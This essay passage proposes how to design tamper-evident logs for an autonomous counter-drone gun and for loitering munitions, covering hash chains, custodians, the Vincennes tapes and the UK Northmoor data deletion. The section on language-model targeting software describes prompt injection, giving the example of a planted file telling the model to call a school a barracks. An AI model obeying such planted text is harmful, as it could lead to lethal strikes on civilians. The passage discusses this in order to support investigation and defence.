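The tapes also helped to explain some of the errors. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. He had the right number but the wrong time, and nobody could have discovered this without a record of when each reading occurred. The tapes also suggested a source for the military code. An operator had selected the airliner at take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. During that time his identification equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the airfield, so it could have picked up a military aircraft parked there. The investigators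 could not confirm where the signal came from.

The Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says* noted that some critics had suspected an Aegis malfunction before the report came out. The tapes showed that the equipment had worked, and a manufacturer with a sound product has the same reason to want a good log. The tapes do not support the stronger claim by Kahn and colleagues, described earlier, that Aegis had correctly identified an airliner. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that nobody had ever advertised that Aegis could identify types of aircraft, and an operator had entered this one as "unknown-assumed enemy". Because the label was wrong even though the system's measurements were right, a log should store the two separately.

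The tapes did not show why several people reported a descent. The investigators thought that one operator might have read out the range and others taken it for altitude, or that he had confused the two on his display. Navy medical staff suggested that, under stress, he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an official Navy history, instead attributes the reports to a change of track number. The system first tracked the airliner as 4474, then changed it to 4131 and gave the old number to an American jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew answered, correctly for that jet, that it was descending at 450 knots.

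The official investigation ruled out a mix-up between tracks, but its finding concerned track number 4131, not the reuse of 4474. Its timeline shows an operator selecting 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before launch, when that track was 110 nautical miles away and moving at 448 knots. This fits Cox's account but does not prove it, because the timeline relies on the crew's memories for what they told one another. A recording of the internal voice circuits might have settled the question.

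Investigators also could not extract data from the large displays, so they could not determine what the captain, who turned the firing key, and two of his senior officers had done at their consoles.

### The fields and what they are for

The battery's log should let an investigator answer each of the questions below without relying on anyone's memory.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs, including radar track, camera picture and any sensor fault | What was in the air, and how well could the battery detect it? |
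| A permanent identity for each object, never reused | Do all these entries concern the same drone? |
| Classification and confidence | What label did the software give it, and how strongly? |
| Software and model version | Which software produced that label? |
| Operating mode, with every change | Should the gun have waited for approval? |
| Limits in force, and who set them | Was this shot allowed at this place and time? |
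| What the screen showed, and when | What could the operator have known, and how long did she have? |
| The operator's identity and every input | What did she do? |
| Each stop command: the press, its receipt at the gun, its physical effect | Did she press in time, and did the stop work? |
| State of the link between console and gun | If she did nothing, could she have stopped the gun? |
| Command to fire, and each round leaving the gun | What made the gun fire, and when? |
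| Result, including where wreckage fell | What harm did the shot do? |

Civilian lists of what a log must record are shorter. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which describes the gaps companies leave when they try to comply with the EU AI Act, checks for the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards, that audit logs capture who approved an action, when, with what parameters and with what outcome. Either list would work reasonably well for software that waits for approval. In the battery's supervised mode nobody approves anything, so a log built to the OWASP requirement would leave the approver field empty, where an investigator most needs information. Neither list includes what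 the screen showed or whether a stop command had any physical effect.

Commands and effects need separate entries because either can occur without the other. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) recommends that a robot record both the movements its control system commands and the measured positions of its joints. The equivalent on the battery is to log the veto press at the console, its arrival at the gun, and a sensor reading that the firing circuit has opened. If only the third entry is missing, the fault lies in the gun, and if the second is missing too, it lies in the link or the receiver.

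Copies of the screen, taken at the announcement and at each change, are better evidence of what it showed than a log of the data that the software sent to the console. If the display froze, that log would look normal while the operator watched an old picture. Screen copies cannot establish whether she was looking, so the log should also record small inputs that help show this, such as when she enlarges the camera picture or moves the cursor to a target.

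A version number in the log is useful only if someone keeps a copy of that version. If the manufacturer has deleted "classifier 17", nobody can test whether it mistakes survey drones for threats. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering each autonomous system together with the state of its model, and tying the weapon's legal review to that registered state. An investigator could then see at once whether the model in use when the weapon fired was the one the reviewers had approved. The log should identify the model by a fingerprint computed from its file, because a technician can load a different file under the same name.

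The log must record the limits in force, including the lowest confidence at which the gun may fire and the sectors and hours in which it may not fire. Without the confidence threshold, an investigator can learn little from a label with a confidence of 0.91, since the gun might have been set to fire at 0.90 or at 0.60. If the commander lowered the threshold the night before, that change helps explain the shot, and the log should record it under his name.

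### A sample record

This is how the log might describe two engagements by the battery on one afternoon, both in supervised mode. In this version of the battery, a veto disconnects the firing circuit until the software drops the target.

| Entry | Engagement 412 | Engagement 413 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Supervised | Supervised |
| Software; classifier | 4.2; 17 | 4.2; 17 |
| Limits | Sectors 1–3 open, sector 4 (farm) closed; confidence of at least 0.90 | Same |
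| Operator; last test of stop control | Operator 7; passed at 06:00 | Operator 7; passed at 06:00 |
| Detected at 2,000 m | 14:02:10.0, 40 m/s, sector 2 | 14:31:05.0, 50 m/s, sector 1 |
| Classified | 14:02:18.0, hostile drone, 0.91 | 14:31:13.0, hostile drone, 0.97 |
| Screen | 14:02:18.0, label and picture, countdown from 16 s | 14:31:13.0, label and picture, countdown from 11 s |
| Operator's input | 14:02:27.0, veto | None |
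| Link | Working throughout | Working throughout |
| Veto received at gun | 14:02:27.3 | None |
| Firing circuit | Open at 14:02:27.6; closed at 14:02:28.4 after the software dropped the target | Closed throughout |
| Drone within 1,000 m | 14:02:35.0 | 14:31:25.0 |
| Command to fire | None | 14:31:25.0 |
| First round; rounds fired | None; 0 | 14:31:25.1; 20 |
| Result | Drone left sector 2 at 14:03:40 | Drone broke up at 14:31:26.6 |
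| Added later by the crew | Civilian survey drone | Wreckage 850 m from gun, no injuries |

In engagement 412 the operator pressed the veto 9 seconds after the announcement, with 7 seconds left on her countdown. The circuit opened 0.6 seconds later, within the 1 second the designers had allowed. The drone then flew into range and the gun did not fire. It had probably not jammed, since it fired normally half an hour later. Without a log of these events, a crew would lack evidence that its veto had stopped the gun.

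The record of engagement 413 is good, but it cannot show why the operator did not stop the gun. She could have stopped it, because she had 11 usable seconds, a working link and a stop control that had passed its test that morning. An investigator would have to ask her why she did not and compare her answer with the copy of the screen.

The last row holds what the crew typed after the engagement. It should stay visibly separate from what the machine recorded, because a person who typed "hostile drone" an hour later may have been inferring that from the fact that the gun fired.

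### Targets nobody attacked

If the battery tracks 200 objects a day and fires at three of them, a log that starts when the gun receives a command to fire would omit the 197 decisions not to fire. Those decisions show whether the software and the operator can tell a threat from a survey drone, and nobody can calculate the operator's error rates, described earlier, without them.

The log must record vetoes because they can warn of a fault before anyone is hurt. Imagine that the software labels the same survey company's drone hostile six times in three weeks, and an operator vetoes the shot each time. On the seventh flight, a tired colleague fails to veto it, and the wreckage kills a farm worker. If the log kept only completed attacks, it would omit the six earlier errors. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), a draft standard for recorders in robots that deal with the public, is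 meant to support investigations of near misses as well as accidents, and a vetoed shot at a civilian drone is a near miss.

The log should also cover objects that the software dismissed by itself. If the software labels an attacking drone as a bird, the operator never sees an announcement and the gun never fires. The only trace is in the sensor record, and a log that begins with the announcement would omit that record.

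When an operator orders an attack aborted in flight, as in the earlier interceptor drone example, the log must record the time of the order, whether the interceptor acknowledged it, and where the interceptor ended up. The log should list an abort that arrived too late as a failed abort. Filing it under completed attacks because the target was destroyed would hide the failures that testers want to count.

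Some developers will want to log a sample of tracks instead. Driouich and colleagues count sampling and manual logging as separate gaps. A sample is adequate for estimating how often the software makes a mistake, but it is useless to the family of someone killed in an engagement that fell outside it.

### Clocks that agree

The console and the gun each timestamp their own entries, so the order of events in the log depends on two clocks. Suppose the gun fires at a drone 25 seconds after detection, and the operator presses the veto at 24.8 seconds, before the shot but too late to stop it. If the console's clock runs half a second ahead of the gun's, the log will show her pressing at 25.3 seconds, as if she had only reacted to the noise of the shot. If it runs half a second behind, the log will show a press at 24.3 seconds. That is still too late by the designers' figures, but close enough to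 the cutoff that the manufacturer could look at fault if its link was faster than usual that day.

In the sample record the veto took 0.3 seconds to arrive, so if the clocks at the two ends disagreed by more than that, the log could show the command arriving before the operator pressed the button. A designer might aim for agreement within 0.05 seconds. Satellite time signals are much more precise, but an enemy who jams the battery's radio link will probably jam those too. An ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose about 20 millionths of a second every second, or 0.05 seconds in about 42 minutes and 1.7 seconds in a day.

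The console and the gun should compare clocks over their own link every few minutes and log the difference. If they correct a clock, they should log the correction as well, or an investigator may find two entries a second apart and not know that the clock jumped between them. Message numbers also help establish the order of events. If the gun's receipt includes the number of the veto message it answers, the operator must have pressed the veto before the gun sent the receipt, whatever the two clocks showed.

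The Vincennes timeline had a similar weakness. Its compilers combined tapes with testimony and written logs, had to estimate some times, and warned that some events might be out of sequence. That engagement lasted 7 minutes and 8 seconds from detection to missile impact. The battery's engagement lasts less than half a minute, so timing errors that the Vincennes investigators could tolerate would make the battery's log useless.

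### How much storage this takes

If each of the 200 daily tracks produces 100 kB of events and 30 MB of video, the battery generates about 7 GB of events and 2.2 TB of video a year. A cheap memory card can hold the events and a single commercial drive can hold the video, so limited storage is a poor reason to leave fields out of the event log.

Moving the data is harder. Over a field radio link of 1 megabit per second, a day's events take under 3 minutes to send and a day's video takes more than 13 hours. A unit could send all the events every night but only some of the video. It might send the video of every shot, veto and abort, plus a random one in twenty of the other tracks so that auditors can look for mistakes nobody noticed. If ten tracks a day involve a shot, veto or abort, this comes to about 0.6 GB, a tenth of the total. The unit should hold the rest for several months before deleting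 it, because a complaint about a death may take that long to arrive.

Logging also takes processing time. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a study of self-driving vehicles, reports that logging every event correctly is very hard in a fast system spread over several computers, and that heavy logging can slow the vehicle down. It doubts that such vehicles can guarantee a record of every detail of an anomaly, so it recommends setting logging standards in advance. For the battery, a sensible standard would put the stop command first, the event log second and the video third. If sixteen drones arrive at once and the recorder falls behind, it should drop video frames first and record how many it dropped, so that nobody later mistakes a gap for a period when nothing happened.

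### Munitions that destroy their own log

A one-way munition destroys its own record when it explodes at its target. A small drone cannot carry the heavy armour that protects an airliner's flight recorder. Even if a recorder survived, it would land beside the target, where the enemy would probably find it first. The munition therefore has to transmit its record before impact.

Before launch, the launch crew's control station can store the picture that the operator approved, the permitted area and time, the software version, and whether the munition may choose another target if it loses contact. In flight, the munition should send its events as they happen. If it saves them for one message at the end, jamming in the last few seconds can block the record of the whole flight.

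A 100 kB event record takes 0.8 seconds to send over a link of 1 megabit per second, but 30 MB of video takes 4 minutes, longer than many munitions need for their final approach. A munition could send the event record and five still pictures of 200 kB each in its last 10 seconds. Each picture takes 1.6 seconds to send, and a munition flying at 50 m/s covers 80 m in that time. Even the latest complete picture would therefore show the target from at least 80 m away, and would miss a person who stepped out of a doorway in the last second.

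The worst case for the log is a munition that finishes its attack after losing contact. The jamming that stops the operator from aborting also stops the munition from reporting, so the engagement with the least human control leaves the least evidence. The control station can at least log the time and content of the last message, which would show the target the munition had selected when contact ended. Silence after that could mean jamming, a crash, an interception or a hit. A second drone that records the strike from a distance can supply some of the missing evidence, if the unit has one available and it can return.

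Commanders may object that transmitting gives away the munition's position and uses power, which shortens its range. Both problems are real, but transmitting in short bursts every few seconds reduces them. If a commander decides to switch off the reports for a mission, the control station should record that decision before launch, because no one will be able to record anything about the strike afterward.

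### Targeting software built on language models

Some targeting software uses a language model, a program trained on text to write answers to requests. A planner might ask it to list likely missile stores near a town. The software then searches a database, passes the documents it finds to the model, and returns a list with reasons. There may be no sensor track or confidence score to record, so the log has to hold text instead. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends linking the user's request, the retrieved data, the model's intermediate reasoning, its calls to other software, any checks, the human approval and the final action in one recoverable chain. It also warns that unless a standard is set in advance, the first requirement will probably come only after an accident.

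The log should include standing instructions that the supplier or the unit gave the model, which the planner may never see. It should store the documents as the model received them. If it stores only a link to an informant's report and an analyst corrects the report a month later, an investigator will read the corrected text and may not understand why the model erred. The log should also include the answers the planner discarded, so that an investigator can distinguish a planner who asked once from one who asked the same question eight times and approved the only answer that named the building he already suspected.

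Keeping the documents also helps to catch prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. An enemy might plant a file telling the model to describe a school as a barracks. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* recommends that organisations keep logs of such attempts. Organisations can recognise many of them only in hindsight, so they have to keep the ordinary documents too.

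Storing the documents for each request takes little space. Forty documents of 30 kB each take up 1.2 MB, so a thousand requests a day need 1.2 GB, or less if the system stores each version of a document once and refers back to it.

The model's stated reasons need more care, because nothing in the way it writes them requires them to match the calculation behind its recommendation. When it writes that a warehouse is a likely missile store because of heavy truck traffic, it chooses words that are likely to follow the text so far, as it does in any other sentence. Its training may also have favoured explanations that people found convincing. An explanation written after the recommendation cannot have caused it. Reasoning written beforehand can influence the recommendation, because the model reads its own earlier text, but it can still leave out something that mattered more.

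An investigator can test a model's stated reason by removing documents from its inputs and running it again. Suppose the model names a warehouse as a target and cites a report on truck traffic. With the same version and inputs, it names the warehouse in 95 of 100 runs. Without the truck report, it still does so in 93. Without an old informant's report, which the explanation never mentioned, the number falls to 15. The informant's report was therefore the main influence, and the truck traffic had almost none. If either of two documents is enough to produce the result, removing only one changes nothing, so the investigator should also remove documents in pairs. To make these tests possible, the log must keep the exact inputs, model version and settings.

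The explanation still belongs in the log, because the planner read it. If he approved the strike because the explanation cited truck traffic that had hardly affected the model's answer, the investigator needs to know both what influenced the model's answer and what persuaded him.

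## Protecting the log against alteration and loss

The record of engagement 412 is a computer file that someone with access and the right software can edit. Mathematical checks can reveal an edit with little computation, but they cannot restore a deleted record, so the army also needs copies and rules about who may destroy them.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a different one. A common function, SHA-256, produces a hash of 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. In a hash chain, the software calculates each hash from the new record and the hash before it:

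hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is record number n, hₙ is its hash and H is the hash function. Each hash after the first depends on the previous one, so the latest hash depends on every record so far.

A toy hash function, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new record, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The starting hash is zero. Each record of the fatal engagement holds one number, the time within the minute in tenths of a second. The console announced the target at 18.0 seconds (180), the operator pressed the veto at 27.0 seconds (270), and the software sent the command to fire at 35.0 seconds (350). The last usable moment for a veto was 34.0 seconds, so she pressed in time and the equipment failed.

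| Record | Original entry | Original hash | Entry after an edit | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, announcement | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 2, veto | 270 | 865 | 345 | 940 |
| 3, command to fire | 350 | 246 | 350 | 577 |

The second hash is 865, the remainder when 31 × 180 + 270, or 5,850, is divided by 997. The third is 246, the remainder when 31 × 865 + 350 is divided by 997.

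A technician at the manufacturer then changes the veto time to 34.5 seconds, half a second too late. If he changes nothing else, an investigator who recalculates the hash for record 2 gets 940, but the log still holds 865. If he replaces 865 with 940, the mismatch moves to record 3, where the calculation gives 577 and the log holds 246. He has to recalculate every later hash to remove the mismatch. Deleting, inserting or swapping records in the middle of the chain also creates a mismatch. Cutting records off the end leaves no mismatch, because a chain that stops at record 2 is still valid.

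The toy function is easy to defeat. An entry of 1,267 gives the same hash as 270 because the two differ by 997. Finding a match for SHA-256 by guessing would take far longer than the age of the universe, even at a billion billion guesses a second.

### A separate custodian for the latest hash

The technician can also recalculate all the later hashes, which takes a laptop seconds even for millions of records. The log then holds 180, 940 and 577 and is as consistent as the original. An investigator who had only that log would conclude that the operator pressed too late.

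Sending a copy of the latest hash to a custodian makes the change detectable. If the battery sent 246 on the day and the log's last hash is now 577, someone has altered a record. The custodian should also store the number of records, so that a shortened log can be detected too. A custodian who has kept one hash for every minute can trace the change to the first minute whose recalculated hash differs.

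The custodian does not need clearance to read the log, because a hash does not normally reveal what went into it. However, a custodian can work out an entry that has few possible values, such as "veto" or "no veto", by hashing each one and seeing which matches, so the software should add a random number to each record before hashing it. The army can then give the hashes to people it would never allow to see the log, such as a court or a parliamentary auditor, or print one a day in a newspaper. At least one custodian should be outside the army's chain of command, because a superior could order a subordinate to replace a hash.

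The custodian's hash protects only the records that came before it. If the battery sends a hash every 60 seconds, the one sent at 14:02:00 does not cover an engagement that begins at 14:02:10 and ends half a minute later. A person would struggle to edit the log before the next hash at 14:03:00, but a hidden program could do it easily. If an attack destroys the gun and its log at 14:02:59, the last 59 seconds of records are lost.

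Sending a hash immediately after every veto, command to fire and change of mode would close most of the first gap. It would not recover the records lost with the destroyed gun, because nobody can rebuild a record from its hash, so the battery has to send the records themselves. The nightly transfer described earlier would leave up to a day of events at the gun. The battery should therefore send each engagement's events immediately, which takes under a second, and send the rest at night.

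How often a system should send its log entries to a trusted machine depends on how soon the designers think someone might take over the system. In the method described in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the system's architect sets this interval and can change it during operation. With a fast, reliable and permanent connection, Schneier and Kelsey would send every entry as it is written, but a battery at the front rarely has such a connection.

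### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey wanted to protect the entries that a machine writes while it is out of contact. The machine attaches a code to each entry, computed with a secret key, much as the console does with its stop commands. With a fixed key, an intruder who stole it could write valid codes for altered old entries. Their machine therefore replaces the key after each entry with a hash of that key, and erases the old one:

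Aₙ₊₁ = H(Aₙ)

The custodian keeps the first key and can calculate any later one by hashing it repeatedly. An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 300 finds only key 301. He can work out all later keys from it, but not key 300, because nobody can run the hash function backwards. He can delete entries 290 to 300, but he cannot write convincing substitutes, and the custodian will discover the gap at the next contact. He can write whatever he likes from entry 301 onwards, and Schneier and Kelsey accept that no security measure can prevent this. If he breaks in after the machine writes an entry but before it replaces the key, he can alter that entry too.

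The beginning and end of the log need protection too. When the log starts, the machine sends the first key to the custodian in encrypted form, so nobody can later delete the whole log and claim it never existed. To close the log, the machine writes a final record and erases the last key, so an intruder who arrives afterwards cannot shorten the log and add a false ending.

For the battery, this method has two weaknesses. First, it works only if the machine's software was sound when it wrote the early entries, so it does not help if the manufacturer built in a fault. Second, anyone who can check the codes can also forge them, because both tasks use the first key. The army could give the first key to one custodian and the hashes to another, so that a forger would need help from both. Digital signatures are another way to address the second weakness, because the machine signs with a private key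 and others check with a public key that cannot produce signatures. The private key must change regularly too, or an intruder who stole it could sign false versions of old entries.

### Proving that one record is in the log

A court investigating the farm worker's death may want the record of one engagement, and the army may refuse to release a million others. A hash tree lets a checker verify that record in fewer steps than a simple chain, which requires working through every link from the record to the latest hash.

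The four-record example in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* shows how to prove that a log contains a particular record. The software hashes each record, which gives A, B, D and F. It hashes A and B together to get C, and D and F together to get G. Hashing C and G together gives one top hash, which goes to the custodian. The army can then prove to a court that record 1 is in the log without showing it the other three records. The army hands over record 1 with B and G. The court hashes the record to get A, hashes A with B to get C, hashes C with G, and checks that the result matches the custodian's top hash.

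Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a million records takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Fifty batteries that each wrote one record for each of 200 objects a day would reach a million records in 100 days. Crosby and Wallach built such a system, described in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, and tested it on 80 million events. Its proof for one event took 3 KB, where a classic hash chain might need 800 MB. Over the battery's link of 1 megabit per second, the 3 KB would take a fraction of a second to send and the 800 MB 107 minutes. Their prototype also added 1,750 events a second on one processor core. At that rate, a battery that wrote 10,000 entries a day would need about 6 seconds of computing a day.

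Crosby and Wallach do not trust the party that keeps the log, even from the start. That party could maintain two versions of history, for example one for the military police and another for a court. Each version would be internally consistent, so the two recipients would have to compare their top hashes to notice. The log keeper must also prove that each new version contains the old one unchanged. If the log had three records on Monday and seven on Tuesday, five hashes are enough for this proof. An auditor uses two of them to rebuild Monday's top hash and all five to rebuild Tuesday's. If both results match the top hashes the auditor already holds, Monday's records are unchanged in Tuesday's log.

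These protections depend on someone checking the log. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident if its keeper knows that nobody will audit a given entry, because the keeper can then alter that entry undetected. They also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. For the battery, an auditor might demand proofs for a few randomly chosen engagements each week, without telling the unit in advance which ones.

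The same idea already protects web browsing. Companies called certification authorities issue the certificates that browsers use to check a site's identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs of these certificates that anyone can audit, so that a certificate issued to an impostor does not stay hidden. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. A 2021 IETF draft of the standard explains that anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log fails to supply the proof, that is evidence that it is not working correctly.

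The battery could give its operator a similar receipt at the end of each shift, covering every button she pressed. If the army later produced a log without her veto, she would have more than her memory to set against the manufacturer's word. Unlike a certificate log, a military log is closed to outsiders, so without her receipt far fewer people would notice a problem.

### Cut links and captured guns

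If jamming cuts the battery off from its custodian for six hours, the custodian misses 360 hashes, one for each minute. When the link returns, a single new hash covers the whole backlog. Until then, a technician who controlled the software throughout could rewrite all six hours of the log. An intruder who arrived in the fifth hour could not alter the entries from the first four, provided the keys had been changing. Since a crew could also unplug the link on purpose, the custodian should ask for an explanation of every long silence and check whether neighbouring units lost contact at the same time.

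Two guns that can still communicate can act as custodians of each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe how each machine sends its latest hash to the other, which writes it into its own log. Anyone who wants to alter part of the first gun's log undetected then has to alter the second gun's as well, and with ten guns this soon becomes impractical. The protection is weaker if one commander controls all the guns.

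Where there is no data link, a courier can carry the hashes on a memory card. Schneier and Kelsey also designed a version for a voice line, in which someone reads out about 22 digits to register a new log, but their shortened hash resists only some attacks. An operator with a field telephone could read all 64 characters of a SHA-256 hash in about a minute, which is reasonable to do once a shift.

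An enemy who captures the gun also captures its log, which he may read to learn how fast the battery classifies drones or which sectors it leaves closed. In Schneier and Kelsey's method, the machine encrypts each entry with a key derived from a secret that changes with every entry, then erases the key and the old secret. The captor can read entries written after he takes control but not earlier ones. Erasing the keys automatically is better than relying on the crew to wipe the machine in a hurry.

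The enemy may also publish a false log that shows the crew shooting at farmers. The army can refute it by showing that it does not match the custodian's hashes. The hashes would also stop the army from dismissing a genuine log as a forgery, a claim that would otherwise be hard to disprove. If the crew is properly ordered to blow up the gun to keep it from the enemy, the explosion may destroy the only complete record of the last engagement. Only copies already sent to the rear would survive.

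### Records that people decide to delete

Schneier and Kelsey write that cryptography cannot prevent deletion. Preventing it takes hardware that does not allow overwriting, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. A year of the battery's events would fit on one 25 GB disc. Someone can still smash the disc or burn a new one with false entries, so the custodian still needs the hashes and preferably a second disc. Crosby and Wallach note that commercial write-only appliances are secure only if they operate correctly.

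A British case shows why it matters who controls the storage. In 2014 the Royal Military Police opened Operation Northmoor, an investigation that included alleged unlawful killings by special forces in Afghanistan. Investigators wanted data from ITS1, the later public inquiry's name for a server at special forces headquarters. The BBC reported that in 2016 a contractor hired by the special forces ran a program on the server that was designed to permanently erase previously deleted files. Deleting a file normally removes only its entry in the disk's index, so specialists can often recover the contents. Programs of this kind overwrite the contents, a process known as zeroing.

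Overwriting unused disk space can be routine maintenance, so the act alone does not prove a cover-up. The stronger evidence is that the military police had told the special forces to keep everything. Forces News reports that the inquiry heard that the police considered the deletion "irreversible" and a "direct disobeyance" of their demands, and that the police were instructed to "take no action". *Probing UK Special Forces War Crimes in Afghanistan* (Norton-Taylor, 2025) reports that the inquiry's chairman, Lord Justice Haddon-Cave, said someone wiped data before the police could seize and examine it. The inquiry has not ruled on the reason. Reuters' *UK’s SAS killings inquiry hits snag with 97-million new documents* (September 2026) noted that the inquiry had yet to produce any findings after nearly four years.

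The Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Chair's update* (2025) confirms that the inquiry learned where to find back-up drives that the Ministry of Defence had said did not exist. With help from the Defence Serious Crime Command, it seized drives holding terabytes of the server's data from special forces sites. Its technicians made a secure master copy and a working copy before planning any analysis. According to the BBC, someone had offered the inquiry access to the back-ups. The recovery therefore depended on one person coming forward, and the design of a log should not rely on that.

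The police never seized the server. *Report to the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (Pughsley, 2024), an expert review by a former chief constable, found that investigators had only searched it by consent, using a search tool. It was unclear what search terms they used. If a search finds nothing, an investigator can't tell whether nothing was there or the terms were wrong. In October 2026, *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry* (Overton, 2026) reported a further allegation that senior officers had prevented investigators from examining key evidence. This is one investigator's account, published by a campaign group.

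If the server had sent the top hash of a hash tree of its files to an outside custodian every night, an investigator could have shown that its contents had changed. With a separate list of the files, also held outside, the investigator could have named the missing ones, but recovering their contents would have required a full copy. The army should therefore send a full copy of the battery's event log, along with the hashes, to a place that the unit and its commanders do not run. Any order to delete the log should require the consent of someone outside the unit, and investigators should be able to copy it without asking the people they are investigating.

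Crosby and Wallach also partly solve the problem of searches. Their tree can carry labels such as "shot" or "veto", and because the hashes cover the labels, the log keeper can prove that a search returned every matching entry. An investigator could ask for every veto in June and know that none was missing. The method works only for labels attached when the system wrote the record, so it would be of little use for searching the free text of old emails.

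### How long to keep records

The Northmoor dates are a better guide to how long to keep logs than the EU's six-month minimum. Pughsley found that senior officers knew of concerns by March 2011, but the police investigation began only three years later, when nearly all the forensic opportunities had gone. Investigators took statements from the soldiers about seven years after the events, and the soldiers consistently said they could not remember specific operations. The police closed the investigation in July 2019 without referring anyone for prosecution. The public inquiry began in 2023 and was still at work fifteen years after the first concerns. A five-year limit would have allowed the army to destroy the records before most of this happened.

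Thirty years would be a defensible minimum retention period for the battery's event log, which at 7 GB a year would take up 210 GB. The selected video described earlier, about 0.6 GB a day, adds 6.6 TB over 30 years, which fits on a few commercial drives. A complaint about an engagement should suspend deletion of every record from that day, including video that the unit would otherwise keep for only a few months. Only someone outside the unit should be able to lift the suspension.

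The army can let auditors check its deletions. Using Crosby and Wallach's labels, it could mark each record with the date after which it may be deleted. After that date, it replaces the record with its hash, which leaves the rest of the tree intact. It can then prove to an auditor that it removed only expired records. Without such a proof, an auditor who finds a record missing can't easily tell whether the army deleted it on schedule or to hide something.

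Automatic deletion is easy to set up and forget, so records can be lost even when no one means to hide anything. If the battery's commander agrees by text message to lower the gun's confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.60, the engagement log will hold the new threshold but not his reasons. If the messaging app deletes conversations after a week, those reasons may be gone before the wreckage report reaches headquarters. Orders that change how the weapon behaves should therefore go through a system that archives a copy of each order when it is sent, because a rule requiring people to save messages later works only if they remember and are willing to do it.

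Keeping everything makes relevant records harder to find. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the ministry had found 97 million new documents, some of them possibly relevant to the inquiry, in a dataset that it expected to be largely outside the inquiry's scope. At a minute per document, reading them all would take roughly 950 working years. A record with a date, a unit and an engagement number is far easier to find. The archive also has to keep the means of reading the log. If the custodian loses the first key after twenty years, nobody can decrypt the log or check its codes. The army could split that key into three parts, any two of which would be enough to rebuild it, and store each part with a different body.

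### Events that nobody recorded

Cryptography cannot detect an event that the software never recorded. If a log leaves out a fatal shot after engagement 411, its hashes, codes and tree are still valid because they cover only what the log contains. Numbering the engagements helps reveal that someone later deleted number 412, but not that the software never gave the shot a number, which can happen when a technician turns on a mode that stops the recording. False entries also pass the checks. If a faulty sensor reports a drone at 50 m/s when it is flying at 30 m/s, the chain preserves the wrong speed.

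Only evidence from outside the software can expose such a gap. An independent recorder is a device that the weapon's software cannot switch off or edit. The battery's recorder should have its own power supply and clock, and its own wires to the contacts of the stop button and to a current sensor on the firing circuit. The battery's software can send it data over an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can come back to the recorder as a command from the weapon. The recorder keeps its own hash chain and sends its hashes to the custodian.

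An investigator can compare the two records. If the recorder shows a burst of current in the firing circuit at 14:02:35 and the battery's log has no entry for that time, the gun fired and the software did not record it. Counting ammunition is a cruder check. A crew that loaded 1,000 rounds, has 940 left and finds only 40 in the log has 20 rounds to explain. The count can't show when the gun fired them or at what, but it reveals the missing rounds even if the log is blank, and it requires only simple arithmetic.

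The recorder logs only the inputs wired to it. If designers connect only the firing circuit, the log will prove that the gun fired but not whether the operator pressed stop. Someone can also disconnect the recorder's power. The custodian would notice when the recorder's hashes stopped arriving, so an unexplained interruption should be enough to take the gun out of service until someone has inspected it.

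## Debug, test and maintenance modes that stop the recording

Shooting takes up very little of the battery's working life. Training, repairs and software updates take up most of it, and each needs the software to behave differently than it does in combat. Training mode puts false drones on the console so that an operator can practise vetoes without anyone flying a real one. Maintenance mode lets a technician swing the barrel by hand, which the live software prevents. Debug mode writes out values that the software normally discards, such as the classifier's running score for each label, so that an engineer can find out where a wrong label came from.

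Engineers usually have a sensible reason for switching off the engagement log during debugging, testing or maintenance. Tracing a sensor fault might mean writing 2 MB of detail every second, which takes processing time. If this lengthened classification by 2 seconds, the operator would have 14 usable seconds instead of 16 against a drone flying at 40 m/s, and none against one flying at 100 m/s. Some faults also depend on exact timing and disappear when the software slows down. Engineers therefore turn off whatever the job doesn't need, and the engagement log is an obvious choice because nobody expects an engagement.

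*Fast or Accurate?*, the study of self-driving vehicles, quotes the US road safety regulator, which wants these vehicles to record, at a minimum, all the information relevant to an event so that others can reconstruct it. An equivalent minimum for the battery would have to apply in every mode in which the gun can fire.

### How the record goes missing

Most software ranks its log messages by importance, from fine detail through routine information and warnings up to errors, and records only those at or above a chosen level. If the manufacturer classes vetoes and commands to fire as routine information, a technician who sets the level to "errors only" to stop a flood of messages also stops the log from recording both. The log would still record a jammed gun, but not one that fired as commanded and killed the farm worker, because nothing in the software had failed.

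*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the report on civilian agents mentioned earlier, asks developers to build the logging and whoever deploys the system to configure it for its setting. For the battery, that division would let the unit reduce logging that might later embarrass it. The manufacturer should instead set a minimum level of logging that covers every field of the engagement record and that no setting can lower.

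Training mode can put the record of a real engagement in the wrong file. The software labels everything that happens in that mode as an exercise and writes it to a separate file, which auditors skip and the unit wipes when the course ends. If the crew has left live rounds in the gun and it fires at a real drone, the software records the shot as an exercise and the unit deletes the entry a few days later. The army also leaves the shot out of the error rates it calculates from live engagements.

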